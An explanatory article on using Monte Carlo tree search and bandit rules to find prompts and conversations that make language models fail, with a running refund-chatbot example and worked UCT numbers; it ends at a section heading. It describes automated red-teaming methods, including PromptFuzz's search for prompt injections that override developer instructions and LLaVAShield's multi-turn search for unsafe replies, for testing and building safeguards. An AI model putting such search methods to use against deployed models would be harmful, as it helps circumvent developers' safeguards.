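# Monte Carlo Tree Search for Finding Inputs That Make Language Models Fail

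## What problem does tree search solve when testing a language model?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is an algorithm for searching through too many possibilities to check one by one. It arranges them as a tree and uses most of a limited number of trials on the branches that have done well so far, and the rest on branches it has hardly tried. The method comes from programs that play the board game Go, and evaluators of language models have since adapted it to find prompts and conversations in which a model misbehaves.

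Suppose an online shop gives refunds only within thirty days. Before it lets customers use a new chat assistant, it wants to know whether the assistant will ever promise a refund on day ninety. The assistant is the *target model*, the language model under test. A *test case* is a prompt or whole conversation that the tester gives the target model, and a *failure* is a reply that shows the unwanted behaviour, here the promise of an impossible refund. The *proposer*, often another language model, writes the test cases (papers also call it the attacker, auditor or mutator). The *judge*, a classifier or language model, gives each reply a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the search receives as its *reward*. The *query budget* caps the calls or tokens that the whole process may use.

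In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), one small model wrote prompts, a target model answered them, and a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be toxic. The experimenters counted an answer as a failure if the estimate passed a threshold they had picked.

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. A twenty-word customer message, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words, can take 10^80 forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and a conversation of several turns multiplies the number further. Testers therefore always work from a sample, and the main difficulty is choosing which inputs to include.

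### What blind sampling costs

The simplest way to choose is to let the proposer write prompts independently of one another, collect one reply to each, and hope. If every try has the same probability p of ending in a failure, then n tries all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the shop assistant promises the forbidden refund in one try out of a thousand, and the budget allows 500 tries. The tester has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing the fault and reporting a clean result. Raising the chance of seeing it at least once from 39% to 95% takes roughly 3,000 tries, or 3/p for a fault that occurs with probability p. A fault ten times rarer takes 30,000.

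A fault that rare still matters because customers send the model far more queries than testers do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even in a shop with only 100,000 such chats, the model would make about a hundred bad promises.

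The single p also hides something important, because prompts differ. For each query Jones and colleagues define an *elicitation probability*: the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and one reply to each, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

They find that much of the risk often comes from the queries with the largest probabilities of failure. In an invented example, one prompt in a hundred makes the assistant promise the refund 10% of the time, and the other ninety-nine never do. The average is still 0.001, so blind sampling does as badly as before, needing about 2,300 tries for a 90% chance of a failure. A tester who knew which prompts were in the bad hundredth would need only 22. A cleverer search tries to close that gap by finding those prompts.

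Jones and colleagues instead measure elicitation probabilities on a small random sample, fit a trend to the ten highest, and extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger sample. In one set of tests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it does not identify the prompt that causes the failure. Search can find that prompt, but because it deliberately looks for failures, the share of failures among its tries does not estimate how often customers would meet one.

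### Slot machines with unknown payouts

Blind sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose new prompts. If the assistant flatly refuses a refund for a pair of shoes but wavers when the item is a gift, more of the next prompts should be about gifts.

This only works if the judge gives partial credit and similar prompts get somewhat similar replies, and neither is guaranteed. If the judge gave a score of 0 to everything short of an outright promise, the search would have no more information to use than random sampling until it found its first failure. If similar prompts got unrelated replies, a high score for one prompt would not help predict the scores of prompts like it.

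Even when both conditions hold, it is unclear how much to rely on early results. The standard example is a gambler choosing among slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. The gambler can put each coin into the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) or use it to find out whether another machine pays better (exploration). Suppose prompts about gifts have averaged 0.4 over ten tries and prompts about late deliveries 0.2 over two. Two tries provide very little evidence, so late deliveries may well be the better subject, but checking uses calls that could have gone to gifts.

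Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, state the problem in terms of *regret*, the expected amount the gambler loses by not always playing the best machine. For a large class of payouts, no strategy can make regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of plays. A gambler who doesn't know which machine is best will therefore lose something, but a good strategy keeps regret within a constant factor of that minimum.

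Testing can also suffer from exploitation without exploration. Hong and colleagues describe proposers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with the judge's score as the main reward. Once such a proposer has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces those few and the prompts lose their variety. Adding a bonus for novelty made the prompts more varied and, in their instruction-following tests, more effective. Their target models, including GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, were small and are now very old, so the scores are no longer a good guide to current models. But the loss of variety has little to do with model size, because nothing in the original reward favours a new prompt over a repeat.

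### The algorithm and its origin in Go

MCTS treats every fork in a tree as its own row of slot machines. In a game, each *node* of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. In prompt search a node is a prompt, a partly edited prompt or a conversation so far. The algorithm repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. *Selection* walks down from the root, at each fork weighing a branch's average reward against how little the search has tried it.
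2. *Expansion* adds a new child to the node where the walk ended.
3. A *rollout* continues from the new node, in the simplest version with random moves, to get an idea of how promising it is.
4. *Backpropagation* carries the result back up and updates the statistics of the node and all its ancestors (it has nothing to do with the procedure of the same name for training neural networks).

Kocsis and Szepesvári calculate that if selective search can ignore half the moves at each of D levels, the work shrinks to (1/2)^D of what it was. With ten levels, that is about a thousandth.

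Their paper is one of two from 2006 that founded the method. The other is Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, a program that played Go on a small 9×9 board. The techniques that worked for chess had not worked well for Go, partly because programmers could not write a formula that judged a position quickly and accurately. Crazy Stone judged a position by playing many partly random games from it.

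Some earlier programs did this too, but they permanently discarded a move once it looked bad. Coulom considered that dangerous inside a tree, because a move can look poor until the search finds the strong follow-up. Crazy Stone gave such moves fewer simulated games but never stopped trying them. The same worry applies to conversations, where an opening question that gets a bland answer may still lead to a failure two turns later. Crazy Stone won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad, although in Coulom's test matches it won at most 36% of its games against GNU Go, an established program.

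Coulom also saw that slot machines are an imperfect model of search. A gambler loses money on every bad play, whereas a search can try many bad moves as long as it finally settles on a good one. A branch's average payout also changes as the search finds better continuations below it. Kocsis and Szepesvári dealt with these changing averages in their algorithm, UCT, which applies a slot-machine rule called UCB1 at every node. They proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and actions, the chance of choosing the wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of trials grows.

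A tester with 500 calls is nowhere near that limit. They also remark that if the search rarely returns to the same node, it performs only as well as unselective sampling. This can happen in a space of prompts where almost every trial could open a new branch.

Later Go programs replaced much of the randomness with trained neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. It beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap in October 2015, and won four games out of five against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor AlphaZero replaced the rollout with a network's evaluation.

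### Searching for failures in aircraft and software

Engineers used MCTS to find failures in other systems well before anyone used it on a chatbot. In *adaptive stress testing*, the system under test runs in a simulator, and the search chooses disturbances such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

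The reward has three parts. A simulated flight that ends in a near-collision earns a fixed bonus. One that ends without a near-collision loses points in proportion to the *miss distance*, the gap between the aircraft at their closest. Each step also adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, which penalizes bizarre flying more than ordinary flying.

The miss distance ranks flights that did not fail, so the search can do better than guessing before it finds its first failure. In a language-model test, the judge's partial credit has to provide this ranking. Lee and colleagues included the probability term because they wanted the failures most likely to happen. Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough (an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment).

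Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near-collision in 18. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these happened because contradictory messages between pairs of aircraft left all three with the same instruction, a rare fault that the developers already knew about and were working on. When MCTS and plain random simulation were given equal computing time on the same laptop, MCTS found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

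The 82 two-aircraft searches that found no near-collision are much less conclusive. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, either no near-collision was reachable from that starting position or the search missed it, and the result does not show which. Similarly, a tester whose search for bad prompts finds nothing cannot tell whether there were none to find or the search missed them.

Random simulation is also a weak baseline. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added a stronger one, the cross-entropy method, which keeps shifting its sampling towards the draws that came closest to failure. MCTS still found more failures, and they were more severe and more likely. Lee and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars that used the same framework with deep reinforcement learning instead of MCTS, so adaptive stress testing does not require tree search.

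Software *fuzzing* looks even more like prompt search. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It starts from a few sample files, called seeds, changes some of their bits or bytes, and keeps any new input that reaches code no earlier input has reached. The kept inputs become seeds too, so the fuzzer must repeatedly choose which seed to alter next from a growing pool.

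Most fuzzers had scored each seed on its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*, recorded which seed each new one came from, forming a family tree, and chose seeds by walking down it. A branch earns reward for code that it covers and its sibling branches do not, and it loses priority each time the fuzzer picks it. After every round, the fuzzer passes the reward and the selection count back up to the root. Ordinary MCTS ends selection at a leaf, but an old seed with many descendants may still be worth altering again, so Zhao and colleagues gave every such seed a copy of itself as an extra leaf. GPTFuzzer later applied this kind of seed selection to prompts.

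AlphaFuzz adds tree search to AFL, a well-known fuzzer. In the tests, each fuzzer ran on each program ten times, for 24 hours each time. On 18 real-world programs from the UniFuzz collection, AlphaFuzz found 53 distinct bugs, AFL found 35, and the best of three other fuzzers found 41. Seven of AlphaFuzz's eighteen extra bugs over AFL came from a single program that converts PDF files to text. On 188 programs with planted bugs, AlphaFuzz led AFL by only 87 to 83. Tree search therefore helped, but how much it helped depended heavily on the program. The best weight for exploration also differed by a factor of a hundred between the two collections, so a value chosen for one problem may not work well on another.

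### What changes with a language model

The aircraft simulator was random too, but Lee and colleagues controlled its random numbers, so they could replay any near-collision exactly. Someone testing a chat assistant usually lacks that control, and the same prompt can get a correct answer now and a promised refund a minute later. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. Even a prompt that fails 10% of the time will give five clean replies in a row 59% of the time, so a search that tries each prompt only once or twice will often abandon prompts that do cause failures. The tester must also decide whether a single bad reply counts as a find or whether the prompt must produce bad replies regularly.

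More replies per prompt would reduce the noise, but each one costs money. A trial takes a call to the target model and usually one each to the proposer and the judge, so 500 test cases can mean 1,500 calls. At that rate, the 2,000 iterations that Lee and colleagues used for a single encounter would take 6,000 calls for one test goal. Fuzzers are much faster, with speeds measured in program runs per second. Jones and colleagues considered repeated sampling expensive even for measurement, so in most of their experiments they used the probability that the model assigned to a particular output. Testers who can see only the model's replies cannot do this.

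Testing a language model also requires a judge, which will sometimes be wrong. A program crash or a distance in feet leaves little room for dispute, but whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" promises a refund is a matter of interpretation. When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a tester making 500 blind tries at p = 0.001 should expect about five false alarms and half a real failure. Guided search can make this worse, because each undeserved high score directs more tries to the same branch.

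## How does a prompt become a node in a tree?

Anyone who wants to run MCTS on prompts must first decide what counts as a position and what counts as a move, because language has no rules that fix the shape of the tree as the rules of Go do. Designers have done this in three quite different ways. Some rewrite the whole prompt at each step, some build a prompt edit by edit, and some have the tree follow a conversation.

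### States, actions and rewards

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of

- a set of *states*, the situations the decision-maker can be in;
- the *actions* available in each state;
- *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a *reward* for each step, which may be zero until the end;
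- a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

The decision-maker tries to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a refund promise in the fifth turn of a chat counts 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, as much as one in the first. This suits a tester who worries most about failures that customers reach quickly, while one who only wants to know whether the assistant can fail at all would leave γ at 1. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses a discount for a problem other than finding failures, choosing which of several language models should answer each turn of a dialogue. A simulated user continues the dialogue to its end, so each choice of model also gets credit for what happens several turns later.

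"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a chat, the state therefore has to contain every message so far, because the target model reads them all before it replies. If a node held only the latest reply, two nodes could look identical and still lead to different answers.

*GLIDE* (2026) represents a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tree in the usual way, with a state at each node and an action on each edge. An MDP has only one decision-maker, whereas a Go player must expect the opponent to find the most damaging reply. The search averages over the target model's replies instead of assuming the worst one, because those replies aren't chosen to defeat it.

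The three designs fill in this scheme as follows.

| Tree | What depth counts | Can an inner node serve as a test case? | Is the next state random? | When does the reward arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | Generations since the starting prompt | Yes | Yes, if a language model does the rewriting | As soon as the target model has answered the new prompt |
| Partly edited prompts | Edits so far | Only if the unfinished prompt makes sense | No, if the action spells out the edit | Usually after the last edit |
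| Conversations | Turns so far | Yes, as a shorter conversation | Yes, because the next state includes the target model's reply | After any turn, or at the end |

### A family tree of prompts

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of complete prompts in which each child is derived from its parent. It tests for *prompt injection*, in which text from a user makes a model ignore the instructions of the developer who deployed it. In one of its two tasks, the model failed by printing a set phrase that it should have withheld, which is harmless in itself. The target model was GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date.

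The root of the tree is a placeholder without a prompt. Below it are 50 starting prompts by human writers. Yu and colleagues chose them from a set of 80 because variations on them did best in a preliminary round. In each iteration, the search walks down from the root to a prompt, and a language model writes a new version of it. The search tries the new version against up to 150 sets of developer instructions, and the reward is the share of them that it overcomes. A version that overcomes at least one set normally joins the tree as a child of the prompt it came from. The walk may stop partway down, as in GPTFuzzer, so that older prompts can have more children.

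One full trial of a prompt takes 150 queries, so the budget of 150,000 queries per task was enough to test about a thousand prompts, or somewhat more, because the search stops testing weak ones early.

There is some reason to record each prompt's parent. Yu and colleagues traced their best prompts back to the starting ones and found that these ancestors were not always the strongest of the original set, and some had done very badly. A search that ranked prompts only by their own scores might have dropped those lineages.

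That does not show that the tree helps. On the set-phrase task, the best prompt from Yu and colleagues' system overcame 75% of the instruction sets on average over five runs, compared with 53% for an adapted GPTFuzzer with the same budget, but both systems choose prompts by walking down a tree. Yu and colleagues also tested five components of their system by removing or replacing them one at a time, but the tree was not one of them.

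*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to questions with checkable answers, such as those on general knowledge and programming. Each node stores a question, the correct answer, the target model's answer and whether the model got it wrong. It also records how many new questions the search has derived from that node and its descendants, and how many of those the model got wrong. A question the model answers correctly can therefore still rate highly as a source of harder ones.

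Huang, Jiang and colleagues call their method MCTS, while Yu and colleagues call theirs a tree search, which seems the better name. Both systems have selection and backpropagation, but neither has a rollout. In ProbeLLM, the step called simulation consists of asking the target model one question and checking its answer. The lack of a rollout is a weak objection to the name MCTS on its own, because AlphaZero had no random rollouts either, and *GLIDE* notes that searches with language models sometimes replace them with a learned estimate.

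The bigger problem is that a family tree of prompts has no sequence of moves to play out. A Go program can reach a strong position only by making the moves that lead there, and it evaluates an early move by what can follow. A prompt is tested without its ancestors, so someone who wrote the great-grandchild directly could send it and expect the same replies.

The tree records only ancestry, which is useful to the extent that prompts inherit their parents' tendency to cause failures. ProbeLLM weakens this inheritance in one of its two search trees by requiring the proposer to write questions on topics unlike those already covered. In PromptFuzz, one kind of rewriting merges two prompts, but the tree records only one of them as the parent. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof for UCT doesn't apply to an ancestry tree, because the tree has no fixed number of steps or actions.

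### Building a prompt edit by edit

A tester could instead build each customer message from five choices: the item, the reason for returning it, how late the return is, the customer's mood and the method of payment. With four options for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 complete messages. A node two levels below the root might represent "a gift, wrong size", with the other three choices not yet made.

The target model can't respond to an unfinished message, so the search uses rollouts, as in Go. In each rollout, it fills in the open choices at random, sends the finished message, and credits the score to the unfinished one. The average score over a number of rollouts estimates how promising "a gift, wrong size" is across the possible endings. Because each rollout gives only one score, at the end, for all five choices, the search needs many trials to find out which of them mattered. Kov, a prompt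 search from 2024, also treats writing a test case as an MDP.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* has the same structure. The system under test predicts an aircraft's path from a set of inputs and gives no feedback until the set is complete. The search therefore collects the inputs step by step and runs the predictor only at the end of the rollout. Each action leads to exactly one next state.

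Sometimes the unfinished prompts are also usable. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) starts from a multiple-choice question and adds distractions one at a time. Every version is still a complete question, so the search can measure the target model's accuracy after each edit. Each node has one child per wrong answer, so three for a question with four options. A node's priority also includes a factor that shrinks with depth, to save computation on long chains of edits. This factor has a similar effect to a discount, although the paper's tree search is not MCTS.

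### Conversations and random replies

In a conversation tree, the action is the tester's next message, and the target model's reply completes the new state. Since replies vary, the same message can lead to different states.

A model can answer the same question in different ways, so a node that stores just one reply can misstate the question's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question about a late gift gets a sympathetic answer 30% of the time and a stiff one 70% of the time. The best follow-up then produces a refund promise with probability 0.4 after the sympathetic answer and 0.05 after the stiff one. The overall probability of a refund promise is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155. If the tree happened to store only the stiff answer, the estimate would be about 0.05, and searching further below that node would not correct it. Asking the same question several times and keeping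 a branch for each reply fixes this, but it multiplies the number of model calls.

Another option is to remove the randomness. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with the target model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, set to zero. That makes a conversation much easier to reproduce. But if the shop runs its assistant at a higher temperature, it can't tell from the result how often customers would get the same reply.

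### One pass through LLaVAShield's tree

LLaVAShield is a safeguard model that flags unsafe content in conversations containing text and pictures. Huang, Peng and colleagues had too few unsafe conversations to train it on, so they used MCTS to generate some. Their proposer was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model that can read images, and their judge was GPT-4o, which gave scores from 1 to 5. In the seven-model tests, each search ran for at most 30 iterations, with at most two children per node and ten turns per conversation.

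One iteration on the shop assistant would go as follows, again with invented scores. A score of 1 means the assistant states the refund policy correctly, and a 5 means it promises the impossible refund.

Selection starts at the empty conversation and moves down the tree until it reaches a node with fewer than two children. Suppose it stops at a one-turn conversation about a late gift. This node has one child, and the search has passed through it twice, collecting a total reward of 0.75.

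Expansion adds one exchange. The proposer reads the conversation and the latest score and writes the next message, the target model replies, and the judge gives the replies so far a 3. If the target model declines to answer, the proposer may try the same turn up to three more times before the turn gets a 1. The new conversation becomes the second child, unless it duplicates the first. The judge sees only the target model's replies, so it can't raise the score because of what the proposer wrote. This would be a problem for the shop, because the judge can't tell whether "Yes, that's no problem" is a promise without reading the question.

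The rollout copies the new conversation and continues it for up to k more turns. Huang, Peng and colleagues set k to 1, so the rollout adds at most one exchange. The search converts only the last score, s, into a reward between 0 and 1 with the formula (s − 1)/4, so if the judge now gives a 4, the reward is 0.75. If the target model had kept refusing during the rollout, the reward would have been 0, even though the new conversation had earned a 3. Selection takes that 3 into account separately.

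Backpropagation then adds one visit and a score of 0.75 to the new node and to every node above it. The gift conversation now has a total of 1.5 over three visits, so its average rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Each node also stores the best score found below it.

A Go program runs many such iterations before playing one move, but a tester can take the best conversation from anywhere in the tree. The search in LLaVAShield stops as soon as any conversation scores a 5.

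Huang, Peng and colleagues obtained 756 unsafe conversations from 348 test goals after filtering. They kept several conversations for the same goal, so the two numbers don't give a success rate. The conversations average just under four turns, and few ran much longer than six. The judge's scores rose with each turn up to about the sixth, but this is weak evidence that longer conversations are more dangerous, because the collection contains only conversations that became unsafe.

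The safeguard, LLaVAShield, seems to have learned from this material. It caught 88% of the held-out conversations with unsafe replies, while GPT-5-mini caught 64%. That test favours LLaVAShield because its unsafe conversations came from the same search, but LLaVAShield also caught far more than GPT-5-mini in two outside collections. It raised more false alarms, however, flagging the user's side in 15% of ordinary conversations, compared with 4% for GPT-5-mini.

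Huang, Peng and colleagues also compared the tree with a *linear search*, a single conversation in which the proposer keeps responding to the latest reply and score and never goes back. They used 60 goals, with GPT-4o as both target model and judge.

| Final score | Goals, linear search | Goals, MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 46 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Average score | 3.22 | 4.62 |

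The difference is large, but MCTS probably used more exchanges. With the settings from the seven-model tests, a linear conversation has at most ten exchanges, while 30 iterations of MCTS can use 60 (one for expansion and one for the rollout in each iteration, not counting repeated attempts after a refusal). A fairer comparison would run several linear conversations per goal and keep the best. If every goal had the same 28-in-60 chance of reaching a 5 in each conversation, three conversations would get there for about 85% of the goals, compared with 77% for MCTS. Goals surely differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, and it would stay at 47% if the same 32 goals failed every time. Huang, Peng and colleagues conclude that MCTS explores more effectively, but their comparison can't separate better exploration from more attempts.

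### Endless moves and disguised repeats

On an empty 9×9 Go board, a program can try each of the 81 places for the first stone once before it looks deeper. There is always another way to begin a conversation, so a search that had to try every option first would use its entire budget on opening messages.

The simplest fix is to cap the number of children per node, but a low cap is risky near the root. With a limit of two, LLaVAShield's search chooses both of its opening messages in the first two iterations, and the other 28 iterations all take place below them. If one opening in ten is good, there is an 81% chance that neither will be, and the search can then only make up for a bad start later in the conversation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also cap the number of children. PromptFuzz doesn't need a cap because its walk can stop at any node, and the flight-path study allows a node more children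 as the search returns to it, a technique called *progressive widening*.

Whatever the limit, the tree can contain only messages that the proposer generates, so it may leave out one that would make the model fail. A Go program has a complete list of legal moves, which includes any winning move.

The other difference is that repeated prompts are harder to detect than repeated Go positions. A program can check whether two Go positions are identical. "Can I return these shoes after ninety days?" and "It's been three months, could I still send the shoes back?" share hardly any words, yet for most purposes they are the same test. If both are in the tree, the search splits its evidence between them and treats the second as unexplored. A tester who finds that both fail may also report two faults where there is one. The problem is milder in trees of edits. If the order of five edits makes no difference,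 120 different paths lead to the same prompt, but a program can detect these repeats because the finished texts match exactly.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues use *embeddings* to catch questions that repeat earlier ones in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the tree used to find new topics, they regularly sort the questions so far into clusters, take one typical question from each, and have the proposer write a question on a different topic.

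However, similarity of topic is an imperfect guide. Questions about a return on day thirty and a return on day thirty-one are almost the same, but the shop's policy gives them opposite answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recognize that a model can fail questions on the same topic for different reasons, so when they group the failures at the end, they add a description of each error to the text before computing its embedding. That description exists only after the target model has answered, so it can help group failures afterwards, but the search can't use it to avoid querying the model with a repeat.

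## How does the search choose which prompt to work on next?

At each fork down the tree, the search has to compare children it has tried different numbers of times. Suppose a node in the shop assistant's tree has had 20 visits. Ten went to child A, a question about a late gift, with an average reward of 0.30. Eight went to child B, a question about a wrong size, with an average of 0.10. Two went to child C, a question about a broken buckle, and both scored 0.

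If the search always chose the child with the highest average, it might never try C a third time. Yet a question that makes the assistant promise the refund 40% of the time has a 36% chance of getting no promise in two tries.

### From an average to an upper bound

The standard remedy, as *Regret Analysis for Hierarchical Experts Bandit Problem* (2022) describes it, is to work out an upper bound on each option's true average and choose the option with the highest bound. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the bound. If n independent rewards all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate δ and solving for ε gives

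ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With an error rate of 5%, C's true average could be as high as 0.87 and A's as high as 0.69. C is therefore the better choice, because two tries leave so much room for error.

A fixed error rate causes trouble in a long search. A child's bound then changes only when the search tries that child, so a good child with an unlucky start can fall behind its siblings and stay there. UCB1 avoids this by lowering the error rate as the search goes on, to 1/N⁴ after N tries in total. The bound becomes

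average + √(2 ln N / n),

where the average and n, the number of tries, belong to the option in question, and N counts the tries of all options together. The logarithm never stops growing, so the score of a neglected option creeps up until the search tries it again. *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011) connects this with the lower limit on regret, which implies that a good strategy must try every option on the order of ln N times.

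UCT applies the same rule at every fork of a tree. N becomes the number of visits to the parent, n the number of visits to the child, and an adjustable *exploration constant*, c, replaces the √2:

average + c·√(ln N / n).

The second term is the exploration bonus. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score is a confidence bound with an error rate of at most N^(−2c²). After 20 visits, this limit is one in 160,000 for c = √2 and one in 400 for c = 1, but 79% for c = 0.2, where the bound gives little confidence.

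The UCT formula is undefined for a child with no visits, because it divides by n, which is 0. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) gives such a child an infinite score, so that the search tries every child at least once. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) instead uses c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1)) as the bonus, which gives an untried prompt a finite score. With N = 20 and c = 0.2, that score is 0.49, so a sibling that averages 0.5 will score higher. The extra 2 under the root also gives the same value of c more weight than it has in the UCT formula, so testers can't copy constants from one paper to another without checking the formula.

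### The example with numbers

With c = 1, the bonuses are about 0.55 for A, 0.61 for B and 1.22 for C. Adding the averages puts C well ahead. If C then keeps scoring 0, the search continues like this:

| Visits to the parent | Visits to C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.22 | C |
| 21 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.01 | C |
| 22 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 | C |
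| 23 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 | A |

Each visit to C shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of A and B rise slightly because N grows. After three more tries of C that score 0, the search returns to A. If the first of those three tries had scored 1, C's average would have risen to 0.33 and its score to 1.34.

With c = 0.2, the scores at 20 visits are about 0.41 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.24 for C, so the search chooses A. The choice changes to C at about c = 0.44, where C's larger bonus offsets A's 0.30 lead in average score. With c = 0.2 and unchanged averages, C gets its third visit only after the parent has had about 240 visits. In a search with 500 calls for the whole tree, C will probably never get that third visit.

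### What the regret guarantee is worth

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced UCB1 in 2002 and proved that it spends few tries on inferior options. If an option's true average lies Δ below that of the best one, UCB1 tries it at most

(8/Δ²) ln T + 1 + π²/3

times on average in the first T tries, according to *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011). Since ln T grows much more slowly than T, the share of tries that go to inferior options falls towards zero.

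With as few tries as prompt testing allows, this guarantee is too loose to be of much use. If the averages of A and B are accurate, the gap between them is 0.2, and in a search of 500 tries the formula allows about 1,247 tries of B. The limit on tries of B stays above the total number of tries until T reaches about 1,460. A limit that doesn't depend on the gaps is also too loose. For K options and t tries, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) limits total regret to 8√(Kt ln t) + 3K. With three options and 500 tries that comes to 781, although total regret can't exceed 500 when each reward is at most 1.

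UCB1 does much better than its guarantee. If A, B and C kept returning their present averages, it would split 500 tries into about 363 for A, 84 for B and 53 for C. The proof is a good reason to expect UCB1 to behave sensibly in the long run, but a tester can't use it to judge whether 500 tries will be enough.

The proof also assumes that each option's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. This assumption fails in a tree, where the average rewards shift during the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof for UCT allows for these shifts, but it helps only in the limit of many trials.

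Regret also measures total reward, which may not be what the tester wants. Huang, Jiang and colleagues give an example of a better goal in ProbeLLM, which searches for wrong answers to checkable questions. This goal counts failures of each kind only up to a cap, after which more failures of that kind add nothing. They consider it hard to optimize directly. Their selection rule adds an exploration bonus to a node's failure rate, so a familiar failure raises the node's priority as much as a new one.

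### When nearly every reward is zero

Until a test case earns a reward, every average is 0 and a child's score is just c·√(ln N / n). Since c and ln N are the same for all siblings, the search picks the child with the fewest visits, whatever the value of c, and so spreads its visits evenly among the siblings.

This makes the search broad and shallow. If each node can have at most two children, as in LLaVAShield's search, 30 iterations of UCT without any reward fill exactly the first four levels of the tree (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 nodes). No conversation in the tree then goes past the fourth turn, even if the settings allow ten, so the search misses a failure that needs six turns of preparation unless a rollout happens to find it.

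Visiting a node's children evenly can also leave coverage uneven. If three of the four children paraphrase the same question, that question receives three quarters of the visits. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) raises this objection for searches over chains of reasoning, where the count for one branch doesn't include what the search has learned from similar branches. Splitting a fixed number of visits evenly among k paraphrases makes each one's bonus √k times larger than if a single version had received them all. With 20 visits to the parent and c = 1, one question with eight visits has a bonus of 0.61, while four paraphrases with two visits each have a bonus of 1.22 each. The paper proposes a learned count that also rises when the search visits related branches.

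If the constant c is large, the search can leave a child soon after it earns a reward. Suppose three children have each had ten visits without success, and one of them produces the first refund promise on its eleventh visit, for a reward of 1. Suppose also that its next visits all score 0. With c = 1, that child gets three more visits before the search goes back to the others. With c = 0.1, it gets 24. Three more attempts will usually miss a fault that appears once in thirty tries.

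Board games seldom have this problem, because every game ends in a win or a loss, and even random play produces some of each unless one side's position is hopeless. Some tests of language models also give mixed results. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, got between 56% and 76% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the collection of starting questions. The newer Grok-4.1-fast got between 35% and 47% wrong. Rewards this mixed make the averages informative, but the averages would be far less informative in a search for a refund promise that occurs once in a thousand tries.

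A more precise bound is available when the rewards are only 0 and 1. UCT with c = 1 gave C a score of 1.22, although the average of such rewards can't exceed 1. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analyse a rule whose bounds depend on how close an average is to 0 or 1. They prove that it attains the lowest possible regret for 0/1 rewards in the long run, and in their simulations it always beat the basic rule, even over short runs. In a simple version of the rule, C's bound at 20 visits is 0.78 and A's is 0.68, so C still gets the next try. One more zero lowers C's bound to 0.64, and the search returns to A. But if every reward is 0, the rule evens out the visits just as UCT does.

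### When the judge uses a narrow part of its scale

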